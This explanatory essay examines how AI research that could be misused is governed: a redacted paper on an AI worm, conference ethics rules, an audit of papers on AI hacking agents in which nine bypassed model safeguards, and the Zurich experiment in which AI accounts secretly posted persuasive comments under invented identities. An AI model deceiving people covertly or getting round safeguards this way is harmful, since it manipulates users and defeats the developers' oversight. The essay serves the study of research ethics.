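O'Reilly expects security teams to notice the unusual network traffic that such a worm creates, and the five days it took to reach half the test network would give them time to respond. Both advantages for defenders will shrink as models become smaller and faster.

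On balance, these considerations support the lab's decision to announce the finding and withhold the code. The announcement gave useful information to a fairly narrow group of attackers, and gave many more defenders another reason to make repairs that were worth making anyway. Releasing the code would have helped many more attackers, but only those defenders with the skill and facilities to test against it.

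Papernot's team might have given defenders a longer private warning. Halstead and Righetti asked their respondents about a related policy, giving vetted defenders a powerful new model four months before everyone else. The typical respondent expected this to reduce the risk from worms, but several doubted that four months would be enough. The Paraphrase team could wait until the DNA companies had a repair to install, but Papernot's team had no similar point to wait for, because the necessary repairs will never all be finished.

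### What outside experts thought

Bob Hutchins, who teaches AI strategy at Lipscomb University, defended the project most directly. He told Live Science that the team was doing "precisely what academia should perform" by studying a real threat in a controlled setting before criminals built one.

The experts who spoke to journalists mostly argued about the size of the threat rather than whether the lab should have published. Tom Vazdar, a professor at the Open Institute of Technology, thought the worm would reduce an attacker's costs to almost nothing and would find another way in whenever someone fixed a flaw. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, was more doubtful, telling The New York Times that AI systems tend to be clumsy and do strange things that can set off alarms. Agee thought that even basic monitoring could detect some of the worm's activity.

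If the sceptics are right, the paper was both less dangerous and less urgent to publish. Their doubts are a clearer objection to the publicity. U of T Engineering News announced that every online device was a potential target. Hutchins called a similar claim "technically correct and emotionally misleading", because any connected device with flawed software has always been open to attack. Dramatic publicity may reach the managers who decide whether to pay for repairs, but it also reaches people looking for a new way to attack, a risk Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

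David Lie, a Toronto computer scientist who commented on the manuscript but did not help build the worm, was more concerned about access to the strongest models. He wanted companies to distribute them more widely so that people could use them to fix flaws. On the day the paper came out, Anthropic announced that it would share Mythos with 150 more organisations.

### What a reader can check

Readers of the redacted paper can examine the experiment but cannot repeat it. The team describes the simulated machines, the kinds of weakness it planted and how often attempts failed. It also explains that it inspected the machines directly instead of relying only on the worm's own records, which the worm could alter. A specialist can use this information to judge whether the network was realistic and the figures are consistent.

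The missing details matter most for the claim that small, free models are dangerous. The worm combined a model with software that the team wrote, and readers can't easily tell how much each contributed. If the worm's abilities came mostly from the software, the danger depends more on the skill of whoever builds the software than on the model. Without the model's name, outsiders also can't compare it with later models or ask whether its developer had tested it for this ability. Publishing the name would probably help attackers much less than publishing the code, so the name may be the redaction most worth reconsidering.

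An independent group could check the result by building its own worm. Success would support the claim but create another dangerous program, while failure might only mean that the group lacked one of the withheld details. Studying the original under supervision would be safer and more informative. However, the lab plans to offer access for "defensive research purposes", which might exclude a sceptic who only wants to know whether the result holds up. The university could avoid this by accepting replication as a reason for access and having people outside the lab judge the applications.

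Papernot has made a similar case for outside checks on AI companies. In September, *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models* (Bresge, 2026) quoted his complaint that "we're relying on trust instead of proof". He wants universities to test powerful systems in contained environments and report honestly on what they find. Readers of the worm paper also have to rely on trust, although the lab is withholding details for safety, not to protect trade secrets. A working vetting process would let at least some of them see those details.

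## Conference ethics rules and an audit of 54 papers on hacking agents

Peer reviewers are another check on research like the Toronto worm. In most sciences they work for journals, but computer scientists publish much of their best work through annual conferences, where a programme committee of researchers reads the submissions and decides which to accept. A paper at a leading conference counts heavily towards jobs and promotion, so these committees can influence researchers without authority over their universities. They can also reject a paper on research that a university's institutional review board (IRB) approved. In its 2026 rules, USENIX, an association that runs one of the main security conferences, tells authors that IRB approval is no substitute for their own ethical analysis, because it does not expect these boards to understand computer security well.

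Security conferences had almost no written rules on ethics before 2013. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues studied 99 calls for papers from the four leading conferences and interviewed 20 researchers, half of whom had chaired a committee. USENIX Security added one sentence on ethics in 2013, and by 2017 all four conferences mentioned the subject. The interviewees most often traced the stricter rules that followed to a scandal over a paper that a leading conference accepted in 2021. Its University of Minnesota researchers had deliberately submitted flawed code to Linux, a free operating system, without its maintainers' consent. In 2022, that conference and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees.

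An ethics committee normally sees only the papers that ordinary reviewers flag. One or two of its members question the authors, and the committee then advises the conference's chairs, who decide. Reviewers who concentrate on the technical work may flag nothing, so one interviewee suggested that the committee also check papers at random. A second interviewee had seen one of the four conferences accept a paper that another had rejected on ethical grounds. Michael Imperiale described the same weakness in biology, where an author can try one journal after another.

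### The Menlo Report and coordinated disclosure

Most of these conferences refer authors to the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethics for computing research. It grew out of arguments over whether researchers could infiltrate botnets, networks of computers that criminals control remotely. It has four principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves whether to take part. Beneficence means reducing harm and weighing any remaining harm against the benefits. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly. Respect for law and public interest means obeying the law and being open and accountable about the work.

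The first three principles come from the Belmont Report of 1979, which also underlies the work of American IRBs. The fourth gives authors more reason to consider people who never took part in a study, such as people harmed when someone misuses the research. Some of Hantke's interviewees found the Menlo Report hard to act on and too tied to the problems of its time. When the principles conflict, USENIX expects authors to explain their choice.

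Researchers have more practical experience with coordinated disclosure. The finder of a flaw normally gives the product's maker time to repair it before publishing. If the flaw affects many organisations, a coordinator such as CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, can pass on the warning. Keeping quiet is also risky, because an attacker may find the flaw independently. USENIX therefore expects researchers to report a flaw as soon as they discover it unless they have strong reasons to wait. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy gives authors until the deadline for replying to reviewers to do so, with rare exceptions. Hantke's interviewees wanted some flexibility, because some companies have broken agreements about timing and hardware makers can take a long time to change a product.

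This custom works when there is a new flaw and someone who can fix it. A program that breaks into computers through publicly known flaws may be just as dangerous, but its developers have no new flaw to disclose.

### What six conferences required in 2026

In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito (2026) compared the rules of six security conferences. In the table, "if relevant" means that a conference encourages the item or requires it only for some papers.

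| Item | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | EuroS&P | ACM CCS | NDSS | AsiaCCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titled ethics section | Required | Required | – | If relevant | If relevant | – |
| Analysis of who is affected | Required | – | – | If relevant | – | – |
| Weighing of benefit and harm | Required | If relevant | Required | If relevant | Required | – |
| Mitigations | Required | If relevant | – | If relevant | If relevant | – |
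| Dual use | If relevant | – | – | If relevant | – | – |
| Ethics-board review | If relevant | If relevant | – | If relevant | If relevant | – |
| Coordinated disclosure | If relevant | If relevant | – | If relevant | If relevant | – |

All six conferences can reject a paper that does not comply with their ethics rules. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS devote only a sentence or two to ethics, which gives authors little idea of what to write.

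USENIX Security asked for the most. Authors had to consider everyone the research might affect ("stakeholders"), including companies and the research team, and separate the effects of doing the work from those of publishing it. They had to describe the harms they had reduced and those they had not, and explain why they decided to do the research and to publish it. USENIX reminded them that sometimes the most ethical choice is to do neither. It also barred authors from going ahead despite a harm they foresaw and then advising others on how to avoid it. At IEEE S&P, by contrast, authors who saw no ethical issues could write just "None" in the required section.

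None of the six required every paper to discuss dual use. USENIX came closest by telling researchers to think broadly about good and bad uses, with the example of anonymity tools that protect people from repressive governments but also hide criminals. ACM CCS's *Call for Papers* referred authors to the USENIX policy. The NDSS Symposium made the ethics section optional but required authors to anticipate and address the negative consequences of publishing. An honest author would have to consider misuse under any of these three policies, but a less careful one could write a page about laboratory accidents without mentioning it.

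The same conferences also press authors to release their materials. In 2026, USENIX Security required authors to share their code and data with reviewers at submission or explain why they could not. If they shared materials, they had to keep them publicly available for the paper to be accepted. Authors could withhold an attack method until defences were in place. ACM CCS encouraged those who could not share everything to provide a partial or redacted version. These exceptions matter for hazardous work, but the default is still to release everything, and authors must justify an exception.

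### Changes for 2027

USENIX Security first required an ethics section in every paper in 2025. Many authors missed the new rule, and Hantke and colleagues report a rejection rate above 20% in the first round, mainly because of missing sections. One former chair told them that almost everyone hated the requirement. For its 2027 conference, USENIX made the ethics section optional but still strongly encourages one. It expects established kinds of research to need little ethical analysis and wants to focus on work with new or substantial risks. The appendix on sharing code and data remains compulsory. Authors may now show reviewers material in confidence, so reviewers can check a hazardous program that the authors do not intend to make public.

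The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy has moved in the other direction on dual use. Under its 2027 rules, papers that develop new tools, including new attacks, should discuss in detail whether and how people could use them for harm. This request addresses the gap in the 2026 rules more directly than a general ethics section does, although "should" leaves reviewers some discretion. Nicolas Papernot, who led the worm project, is on the symposium's programme committee.

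### How the audit worked

Happe and Cito also examined how authors had reported ethics in 54 papers about AI agents that attack computer systems. Security firms carry out such attacks for clients who want to know how an intruder would get in, a service called penetration testing. An AI agent that does this well could also attack someone who never agreed to a test, and it might become more dangerous whenever its owner switched to a better model.

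The researchers found 35 of the 54 papers by searching Scopus, a database of academic publications, which returned 215 candidates. To include work that had appeared only as preprints, they then looked at another 186 papers that cited two influential early studies, and kept 19. Each paper had to present an agent that carried out attacks and report results from running it. They left out capability evaluations and benchmarks, so their findings don't apply to the hazardous-knowledge tests that AI companies and universities run.

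They scored each paper on eleven questions, drawn mostly from the Menlo Report and the conferences' rules:

- Did it discuss ethics?
- Whom did it expect to benefit?
- Did it weigh benefits against harms?
- Did it recognise dual use?
- Did it consider how better AI models would change the risk?
- How did the team protect the experiment?
- Did an ethics board take part where one should have?
- Did the team report new flaws to the people who could fix them?
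- If it got round an AI model's safeguards, did it tell the model's developer?
- What did it release?
- Did it advise defenders?

For most questions, Happe and Cito recorded whether each paper addressed the point explicitly, partly or not at all. Happe scored all 54 papers, and two AI models scored them separately as a check. The two researchers then reviewed every disagreement. The 54 papers included their own 2023 paper.

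### What the papers reported

| What the paper did | Share of 54 papers |
|---|---|
| Described protection for the experiment | 91% |
| Recognised dual-use risk | 57% |
| Released its code | 39% |
| Had a separate ethics section | 37% |
| Gave defenders any advice | 31% |
| Reported a concrete mitigation | 15% |
| Weighed harms and benefits and explained its decision | 7% |

Most teams took precautions to keep their agent from escaping or damaging the wrong machine. These precautions protect the laboratory, but anyone who downloads the code can remove them. Eleven percent of the papers withheld the full program but printed instructions that drove the attack. Only 7% reported withholding or restricting the code for safety, and 43% did not state whether it was available.

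Nine teams had deliberately bypassed an AI model's safeguards, and none reported telling the developer. Happe and Cito suspect that researchers see the bypass as a by-product of their work rather than a weakness worth reporting. If so, researchers have not yet extended the custom of coordinated disclosure to AI models, even though a developer might be able to fix the problem.

The audit's main finding is that 57% of the papers recognised dual-use risk but only 15% offered a mitigation, though the second figure depends on what counts as one. The audit counted disclosing a weakness, restricting access for safety, and giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Including general advice, such as closing known weaknesses, raises the figure to 33%. That seems fairer, because nearly all of the agents used known attacks, and ordinary remedies work against those whether or not an AI system carries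 them out. Even by this looser standard, 15 of the 31 papers that recognised dual-use risk offered no mitigation.

Of the papers that released code or attack instructions, 70% recognised dual-use risk, compared with 44% of the others. Perhaps authors who released something felt more need to justify themselves. In any case, a paragraph about misuse is poor evidence that a team withheld anything.

The audit measures what authors wrote, so it misses any precautions they may have taken but did not mention, such as keeping code private for safety. Most of the papers came out before the 2026 rules, so they show how authors behaved without such rules and are not evidence that the rules failed. Many appeared at smaller conferences or only as preprints, where the six sets of rules would not have applied anyway.

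Happe and Cito doubt that the new rules will close the gap, because authors can meet most of them by describing harms without preventing any. Research on an agent that attacks simulated machines through known flaws needs neither ethics board review nor coordinated disclosure. Happe and Cito would rather conferences ask authors directly how they will control release and what defenders can do.

### What a sufficient statement contains

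*A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) suggests that authors may write weak ethics statements because they are unaware of their work's implications. An invented paper can illustrate the seven items in the first table. Suppose a university team builds an AI agent that breaks into the timetable software that 400 schools use. In tests, the agent gets into 13 of 20 simulated servers, one of them through a flaw nobody knew about. Twelve school technicians then try to spot the agent's activity in the servers' records.

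The team puts its analysis in a titled ethics section. There, the team lists the people the work could affect: pupils, school staff, the software company, the AI developer, the technicians and the researchers. It also considers people who might misuse the agent, which only 17 of the 54 audited papers did.

The team weighs the agent's benefit to schools against the harm it could do. A professional security test costs a school £3,000, which few can afford, and the agent does a similar job for £30. But someone with little skill could use the agent to attack all 400 schools in a weekend. The team says it ran the experiment because nobody knew whether such cheap tests would work. It decides to publish the results but not the code, since schools can act on the results without it. As an example of dual use, the team describes a criminal who copies pupils' medical notes and demands money from their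 schools. It adds that with a better AI model and no other changes, the agent might get into 19 of the 20 servers.

To limit harm, the team kept the simulated servers off the internet and listed the signs that helped technicians notice the agent. The paper gives the dates on which the team reported the flaw and the company issued a fix, both before the paper was submitted. The team also told the AI developer that the agent had bypassed the model's safeguards. It admits that some schools will be slow to install the fix and that a skilled reader could build a similar agent. It reports that the university's ethics board approved the study of the technicians but did not assess the agent.

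A reviewer can dispute each point in this statement. They might ask whether the list of warning signs would help attackers avoid detection, or whether the team could have tested a less capable agent. They could question the Toronto worm paper's account of its containment and redactions in the same way. A promise to "help defenders" would give them almost nothing to examine.

### Machine-learning conferences

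In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper, including theoretical work, to include a statement of its broader impact on society. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* warned in 2021 that authors lacked established examples to follow and that the effects of research are inherently difficult to predict. NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist that year.

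Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues analysed the 2020 statements and concluded in 2022 that such a requirement needs clear guidance and the right incentives. Happe and Cito cite that analysis and think their own audit supports a similar lesson, that a norm alone does not make authors deal with harm.

By 2025 the NeurIPS checklist required authors to answer a question about safeguards for releasing models or data with a high risk of misuse, though they could answer that it did not apply. None of the six security conferences asked every author that question in 2026. NeurIPS also has ethics reviewers for papers that ordinary reviewers flag, much as the security conferences do. Several of Hantke's interviewees wanted security conferences to adopt a similar checklist, with room for explanation. It would prevent rejections over a missing section, though authors could tick the boxes without thinking,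 as they do when they copy a paragraph.

### Review after the work is done

Conference reviewers see a study only after the researchers have finished it, so they cannot undo harm to participants, and the public may already have the paper. USENIX Security, IEEE S&P and NDSS let authors post a preprint while the paper is under review, although NDSS discourages it. Conferences have sometimes accepted a controversial paper and printed an ethical warning on its first page, but one of Hantke's interviewees noted that the preprint still circulates without the warning.

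Supporters of conference review reply that the prospect of rejection changes what researchers do next time. Two interviewees also dismissed the worry that authors would publish elsewhere, since a paper at a lesser conference has little impact and does little for a career. That is a good answer when the problem is how the researchers treated people, but a much weaker one for an information hazard, because an attacker who wants a working program does not care where the paper appeared.

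The rules may still help if they make researchers think about ethics earlier. More than half of the interviewees said ethics sections helped them reflect on their work, and one now uses the analysis written for USENIX in 2025 as a basis for later papers. But two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or having an AI model write the section. The interviewees were volunteers, who may care more about ethics than most of their colleagues.

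Three of the junior researchers wanted to consult an ethics committee before starting a project, but at least four senior researchers thought committees had too little time for such consultations. An earlier advice service had closed because few people used it, and the researchers who most need advice may not realise that they do. Other proposals include registering a study's plan in advance and sharing review boards between institutions. Universities can also make review a condition of funding, as Stanford has done, so that researchers face review before they have built anything.

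## University committees in Zurich, Stanford and Germany

Reviewing a study before it starts does little good if researchers can ignore the advice. In 2024 and 2025, a team at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on Reddit to measure how well AI can persuade people in real life. An ethics committee at the university had advised the team to follow the site's rules, but the team broke them. Stanford University ties its review to grant money, which makes the review harder to ignore. Germany has more than 120 committees that advise on research people could misuse but cannot forbid it.

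### The Zurich experiment

The team chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users mark the comments that change their minds, which gave the researchers a ready-made measure of persuasion. Their accounts posted 1,783 comments over four months, according to The Decoder. To personalise some of them, the team used a second AI system to guess people's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts. The team falsely told that system that the users had agreed to donate their data, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reported. The accounts also claimed invented identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it.

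In a draft of their findings, quoted by iAfrica, the researchers reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones. The personalised comments did best, changing people's minds 18% of the time. If the sixfold figure refers to these, human comments succeeded about 3% of the time. The researchers also wrote that nobody on the forum had suggested that an AI might be writing the comments, and concluded that networks of AI accounts could blend into online communities.

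The Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers later described the study as approved. The university told 404 Media that the committee's recommendations are not legally binding and that researchers are responsible for their own projects. The Decoder reported that the forum's moderators accused the team of switching to personalised comments without a further ethics review. If they are right, the committee had not assessed the most intrusive part of the experiment.

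The forum's volunteer moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended. They told users in April 2025, after more than a month of exchanges with the researchers. They also complained to the university and asked it to block publication. In a reply quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the university said that blocking publication was outside its remit, and that the insights were too important to suppress when the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. According to the moderators, the university had given the principal investigator a formal warning.

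Reddit's chief lawyer then announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. The researchers decided not to publish, and the university said it would investigate. The ethics committee planned to review studies more strictly, consulting online communities before experiments on their platforms.

By then the draft was public, and Retraction Watch kept a copy after the original link stopped working. The decision not to publish therefore did little to keep the finding from anyone who wanted to run a similar campaign. But it meant that the paper never went through peer review, and because the authors have stayed anonymous, other scientists cannot easily question them. None of the three pieces of advice the university disclosed dealt with misuse of the results.

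### Consent and the case for field experiments

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said that revealing the AI's role would have made the study impossible. They have a point, because someone running a real influence campaign would not label the comments, and people who know they may be reading AI-generated text are likely to be more guarded. Testing whether unsuspecting people would notice therefore requires participants who have not been told. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, the researchers also thought their work could help communities defend themselves against malicious uses of AI.

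But this argument justifies less deception than the team used. Researchers can hide who wrote a comment without claiming to be a rape survivor or guessing a stranger's ethnicity. Even if real manipulators would do both, the team could have tested those techniques on volunteers. For example, people could agree to spend four months on a private forum where some accounts might be deceptive, and learn the details afterwards. The volunteers would be somewhat more suspicious than ordinary users, so the experiment would probably understate the effect, but even a low estimate can show that a danger is serious.

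OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness without unwitting participants, using a downloaded copy of discussions from the same forum. That method can compare an AI's arguments with human ones, but it can't show whether the person who started a discussion would have changed their mind.

The Zurich experiment was also an imperfect measure of real-life influence. People visit r/ChangeMyView to hear opposing arguments, so they may be easier to persuade than most. The mark they give when a comment changes their view doesn't show that they still hold the new view a week later. The strongest finding was probably that nobody publicly questioned the accounts, which was also the part that most needed secrecy.

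Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried about the forum, which depends on its members believing they are arguing with people. Asking the moderators first would have given the community some say without warning each user. The moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them beforehand, though they might well have refused this study.

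### How Stanford's review works

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began in 2020. It covers the risks that an IRB leaves out, namely those to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. Most AI research at Stanford needs no IRB approval, but most researchers need money, so the founders made the review a condition of grants from a large AI funding programme on campus. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, describe the process:

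1. Researchers attach a statement of at least a page to their grant application. They describe the project's main risks, the principles that people in their field should follow to reduce them, and the design choices that put those principles into practice.
2. The funding programme judges the applications on scientific merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two faculty members read each proposal, one from the broad field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases.
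4. The panel either clears the project or asks the researchers to respond. The panel's chairs handle the exchange, which can go through several rounds.
5. The panel makes a recommendation. The programme takes the final decision and releases the money.

The panel gives feedback over one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*. The founders added the request for principles and design choices because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. The form also has a direct question about risks to society, which applicants might otherwise overlook. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* describes an earlier case in which a funder asked applicants about risks. Most applicants wrote about minor risks, such as laboratory safety, and none discussed future effects on society.

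One Stanford team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work. The researchers recognised that oppressive employers or governments could use the sensors for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. After a meeting and a written exchange, the researchers agreed to explain the privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project, and the panel accepted this. The commitment was modest, since an employer who copies the sensor can leave out the protections, but the researchers had not offered it before the review.

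### What the evaluation found

In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked researchers for a response on all six large proposals and on ten of the 35 smaller ones (29%), and three of those ten went through several rounds. It eventually supported all 41. Panellists identified new risks in 26 of the smaller proposals. Researchers had raised dual use in ten, and panellists raised it in another eight.

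Researchers from 23 of the smaller projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design, though with so few answers the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. In interviews with researchers from 15 projects, four people could name a concrete change. One engineer said the team might reorganise its whole project around privacy. Another engineer, who had gone through several rounds, found the last one "a little bit like busy work".

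The evaluation doesn't show that the review prevented any harm. Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure attitudes beforehand, so some researchers might have made the same changes without the review. A few had chosen this grant programme because of the review, which makes them unusually sympathetic to it. Nobody followed the projects long enough to see whether anyone misused the results. Of the respondents, 73% thought the review had reduced the chance of public criticism, but that could be because the projects would do less harm or only because researchers would describe them better.

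Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which runs the funding programme, told the National Science Foundation that the panel had reviewed over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million, and worked with over 250 researchers by November 2024 (Stanford HAI, 2024). Deliberate misuse was the second most common risk, after bias, and came up in 61% of HAI's projects.

One of those projects resembled MegaSyn. The researchers wanted to predict the toxicity of new chemicals, and an example on the ESR form helped them realise that people could use the tool to develop poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor what people did with it. The panel thought such an attractive tool needed stronger safeguards, so the researchers consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, but found the existing guidance inadequate. They went back to the ESR, which started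 work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The Stanford team began to think about misuse while filling in a form, before the grant money arrived, whereas Ekins and Urbina already had their software when an invitation to speak about misuse at a conference first made them consider it.

Bernstein and colleagues hoped other universities would copy the scheme and offered to share their forms and procedures. They reported interest from companies, but no other university appears to have adopted the whole process. The European Union had already put ethics review at a similar stage in Horizon 2020, its research funding programme for 2014 to 2020. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants filled in a checklist of ethical issues and outside experts screened proposals after the scientific evaluation.

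### Germany's committees

The H5N1 dispute also led to a new system in Germany. In 2014, the German Research Foundation (DFG), the main funder of the country's university research, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, recommended that research institutions set up committees for the ethics of "security-relevant research". The term covers work that could produce knowledge, products or technologies that people could misuse to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. They call such research "of concern" if the misuse could follow directly and the damage could be considerable.

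At the end of 2025, more than 120 of these committees or similar bodies served over 300 institutions, according to DFG and Leopoldina's *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, a guide to the committees' work. About a third of the institutions rely on medical ethics committees that have taken on the extra task. Some smaller institutions share a committee, such as a group of 15 Bavarian universities. The committees cover every discipline. The guide's examples include social science that makes disinformation campaigns more efficient, a category that would plausibly include an experiment like Zurich's.

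German committees see few cases. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert (2024), in *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation*, a report for the DFG and the Leopoldina, counted at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023, or about 15 a year nationwide. The committees advised against nine outright. The true numbers are higher, because only about half of the institutions' contact people answered the latest survey. Of the 59 committees at those institutions, 11 reported advising on a total of at least 30 projects in 2022 and 2023.

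The report concludes that research of concern is a rare exception. That may be true, but the number of cases committees receive is weak evidence about the number of hazards, because researchers who have never heard of a committee will not send it their projects. The contact people estimated that their committee's visibility within the institution was below 50% on average.

In 2022 and 2023 the committees cleared at least seven projects without conditions and eleven with conditions. They asked some researchers working on pathogens to consult them again before publishing risky results, and advised others to use stricter containment or avoid creating previously undescribed pathogen variants. They rejected two projects outright, one because they considered it an arms collaboration and the other because its Chinese partners worked with the military. Both rejections concerned a project's purpose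 or the people involved, rather than a finding that would be dangerous regardless of who had it.

### What the German committees can do

The DFG and the Leopoldina provide a model statute, revised in December 2025, that institutions can adapt. Under the statute, researchers should apply to the committee before they start a potentially security-relevant project, or as soon as they notice a risk in an ongoing one. The committee can also open a case itself after a tip-off, and members of the institution must then answer its questions truthfully and hand over relevant documents.

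The chair makes a first assessment within two weeks. The committee can clear harmless projects at that point by unanimous vote, and the others go to a formal review that should take no more than four weeks. The researchers have a right to comment on the facts, see anonymised versions of the expert reports and submit reports of their own. Committee members who work on the project or have a conflict of interest may not take part, which avoids a weakness in Navaie's proposal for alignment research. Members who disagree can attach a dissenting opinion.

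The committee can approve the project, approve it with conditions or recommend against it, but its decision does not bind the researchers. Under the model statute, they cannot appeal to a separate body. A negative vote could still leave them unable to fund or publish the work, because funders and publishers increasingly ask for the committee's vote. The institution's leaders also receive a copy of any negative vote.

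The guide offers questions to ask about each case rather than "red lines" that research may never cross. One question, about uplift, is whether the project would add to a risk or whether comparable results are already public. Another is what harm might follow from not doing the research. To reduce a risk, the committee can suggest a different method, a delay in publication, or a paper that leaves out the most sensitive results or makes them available only on request. The guide warns that redaction makes findings harder to reproduce, and reserves complete secrecy for special cases.

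The DFG and the Leopoldina have no separate procedure for AI, but they name its combination with biotechnology, engineering and biometrics as a growing source of risk. Several members of their joint committee on security-relevant research tested the questions by reviewing the MegaSyn study as if its researchers had asked for advice. The exercise suggests that the questions can be applied to AI, but in the real case no committee received such a request. Only two of the 15 cases from 2022 and 2023 with a recorded discipline were in computer science. Some institutions have adapted their own forms. The informatics department at the University of Hamburg, for example, asks researchers about dual use as well as about participants and data protection.

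### Early assessment and the proposal for a veto

Brenneis (2025), in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, argues that safeguards must come early in research because AI is so difficult to govern. Early on, researchers can still easily choose a harmless substitute or a less capable system. One Stanford interviewee said the panel's concerns about data collection came too late, because the researchers already had the data.

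A single early review is not enough, because people know least about a project's risks at the start. The Zurich team reportedly changed its method along the way, and a team training a model may not know what the model can do until it has been trained. The German model statute requires researchers to report serious or unexpected risks immediately, after which the committee can add conditions or withdraw its approval. Stanford planned to ask for updates in researchers' annual reports, but a project can change a great deal in a year.

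Some researchers think advice is not enough, however early it comes. In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) want institutions to have a protected power to block the transfer or deployment of research. Their main concern is military use of AI. They think responsibility is spread across so many people that nobody has to stop a harmful project. They also think that institutions that show restraint lose money to those that don't, and that institutions can end up writing ethics assessments instead of changing decisions.

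A committee could use the veto only for reasons set in advance, such as a credible military use, surveillance of marginalised groups or a breach of international law. Members would decide collectively, with a right of appeal and protection from retaliation. Communities exposed to the technology would have as much voting power as technical experts. The veto would not require a new treaty, because universities could write it into their contracts and funders could write it into their grants.

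Sahoo and colleagues illustrate the problem of shared responsibility with a simple formula. If n actors share responsibility equally, and α is the chance that each additional actor coordinates with the rest, the fraction of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

ρ = α^(n−1) / n

With six actors and α = 0.95, ρ is about 0.13, so only 13% of the responsibility is enforceable. With a veto, they set ρ to 1, which assumes that the veto works perfectly. The formula therefore makes their argument precise but provides no evidence that a veto would work. A real veto committee could miss a risk, give in to pressure or, as they acknowledge, come under the control of hostile actors.

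The veto would also do little about information hazards, because it is meant to cover transfer and deployment but not inquiry or publication. That limit makes it easier to reconcile with academic freedom, but a dangerous paper can cause harm without any formal transfer. Sahoo and colleagues elsewhere suggest that institutions could delay publication until someone has assessed the risk. A committee that could enforce such a delay would have some power over publication.

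### Comparing the arrangements

| | Zurich's faculty committee | Stanford's ESR | German model statute | Proposed veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A project put to the committee | An application to a participating grant programme | A request from the researchers, a tip-off or a legal duty | A harmful use named in advance |
| Timing | Before the study | After merit review, before the money | Before the work, and again if new risks appear | Before transfer or deployment |
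| Expertise | Arts and social sciences | At least two faculty members with different perspectives | At least five members, including a lawyer and an ethicist where possible | Technical experts, ethicists and affected communities |
| Power | Advice | Recommendation to the funder | Advice, copied to the institution's leaders | Binding refusal |
| Appeal | None reported | Discussion with the panel, then the funder decides | Right to be heard, but no appeal body | Required, but without a detailed procedure |

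The Zurich committee had the right expertise and saw the problem in time. It lacked the power to enforce its advice, and perhaps also a rule that researchers must return to the committee when they change their method. A German committee could have required the team to answer questions but could not have stopped the study. The proposed veto would not have applied, because the harm came from the research itself.

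Stanford's ESR might not have stopped the experiment either. Its approval is a condition of receiving a grant, and posting comments on a website costs so little that the team could have gone ahead without one. An American IRB could have forbidden the experiment to protect the forum's users, but it probably would not have considered whether the results would help propagandists. The ESR is supposed to consider that and leave consent to the IRB. A university that wanted to review both consent and misuse would need both committees, or one with a wider remit.

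Requiring review before funding has more effect on expensive work. AI research that needs a great deal of computing power usually needs a grant, so the researchers must go through the review even if they had not heard of it. The German system relies more on researchers recognising a hazard, though it also covers unfunded projects if a colleague reports them.

### Academic freedom and review by peers

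Any of these committees could deter legitimate research. Some of the Stanford interviewees feared that a panel with the power to reject proposals would start to score them on social good as well as science. One engineer argued that results that might be harmful were even more important to investigate. In the survey, though, 20 of 26 respondents agreed to some extent that the panel should be able to reject proposals, and only one disagreed. Several interviewees wanted the panel to reject a proposal only after repeated attempts to fix the problem.

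Bernstein and colleagues reply that the ESR does not threaten academic freedom because researchers can look for money elsewhere. That is a reasonable defence of one programme at one university, but it becomes weaker as more funders adopt the same review, especially for researchers whose projects need a large computer and cannot go ahead without funding. Bernstein and colleagues hope that more funders will adopt it, and they concede that the question would then need more thought.

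The German defence of these committees is that scholars run them. The academic senate or a similar body appoints the members, who take no instructions, and at least half must be scholars or scientists. This protects researchers from politicians and donors better than from colleagues, who may dislike a rival's approach or consider a whole subject disreputable. Stanford's panellists comment anonymously in the first round, which lets them be frank with powerful colleagues but makes a grudge harder to detect. The German rules on conflicts of interest, written reasons and dissenting opinions protect against grudges better than having peers as members does.

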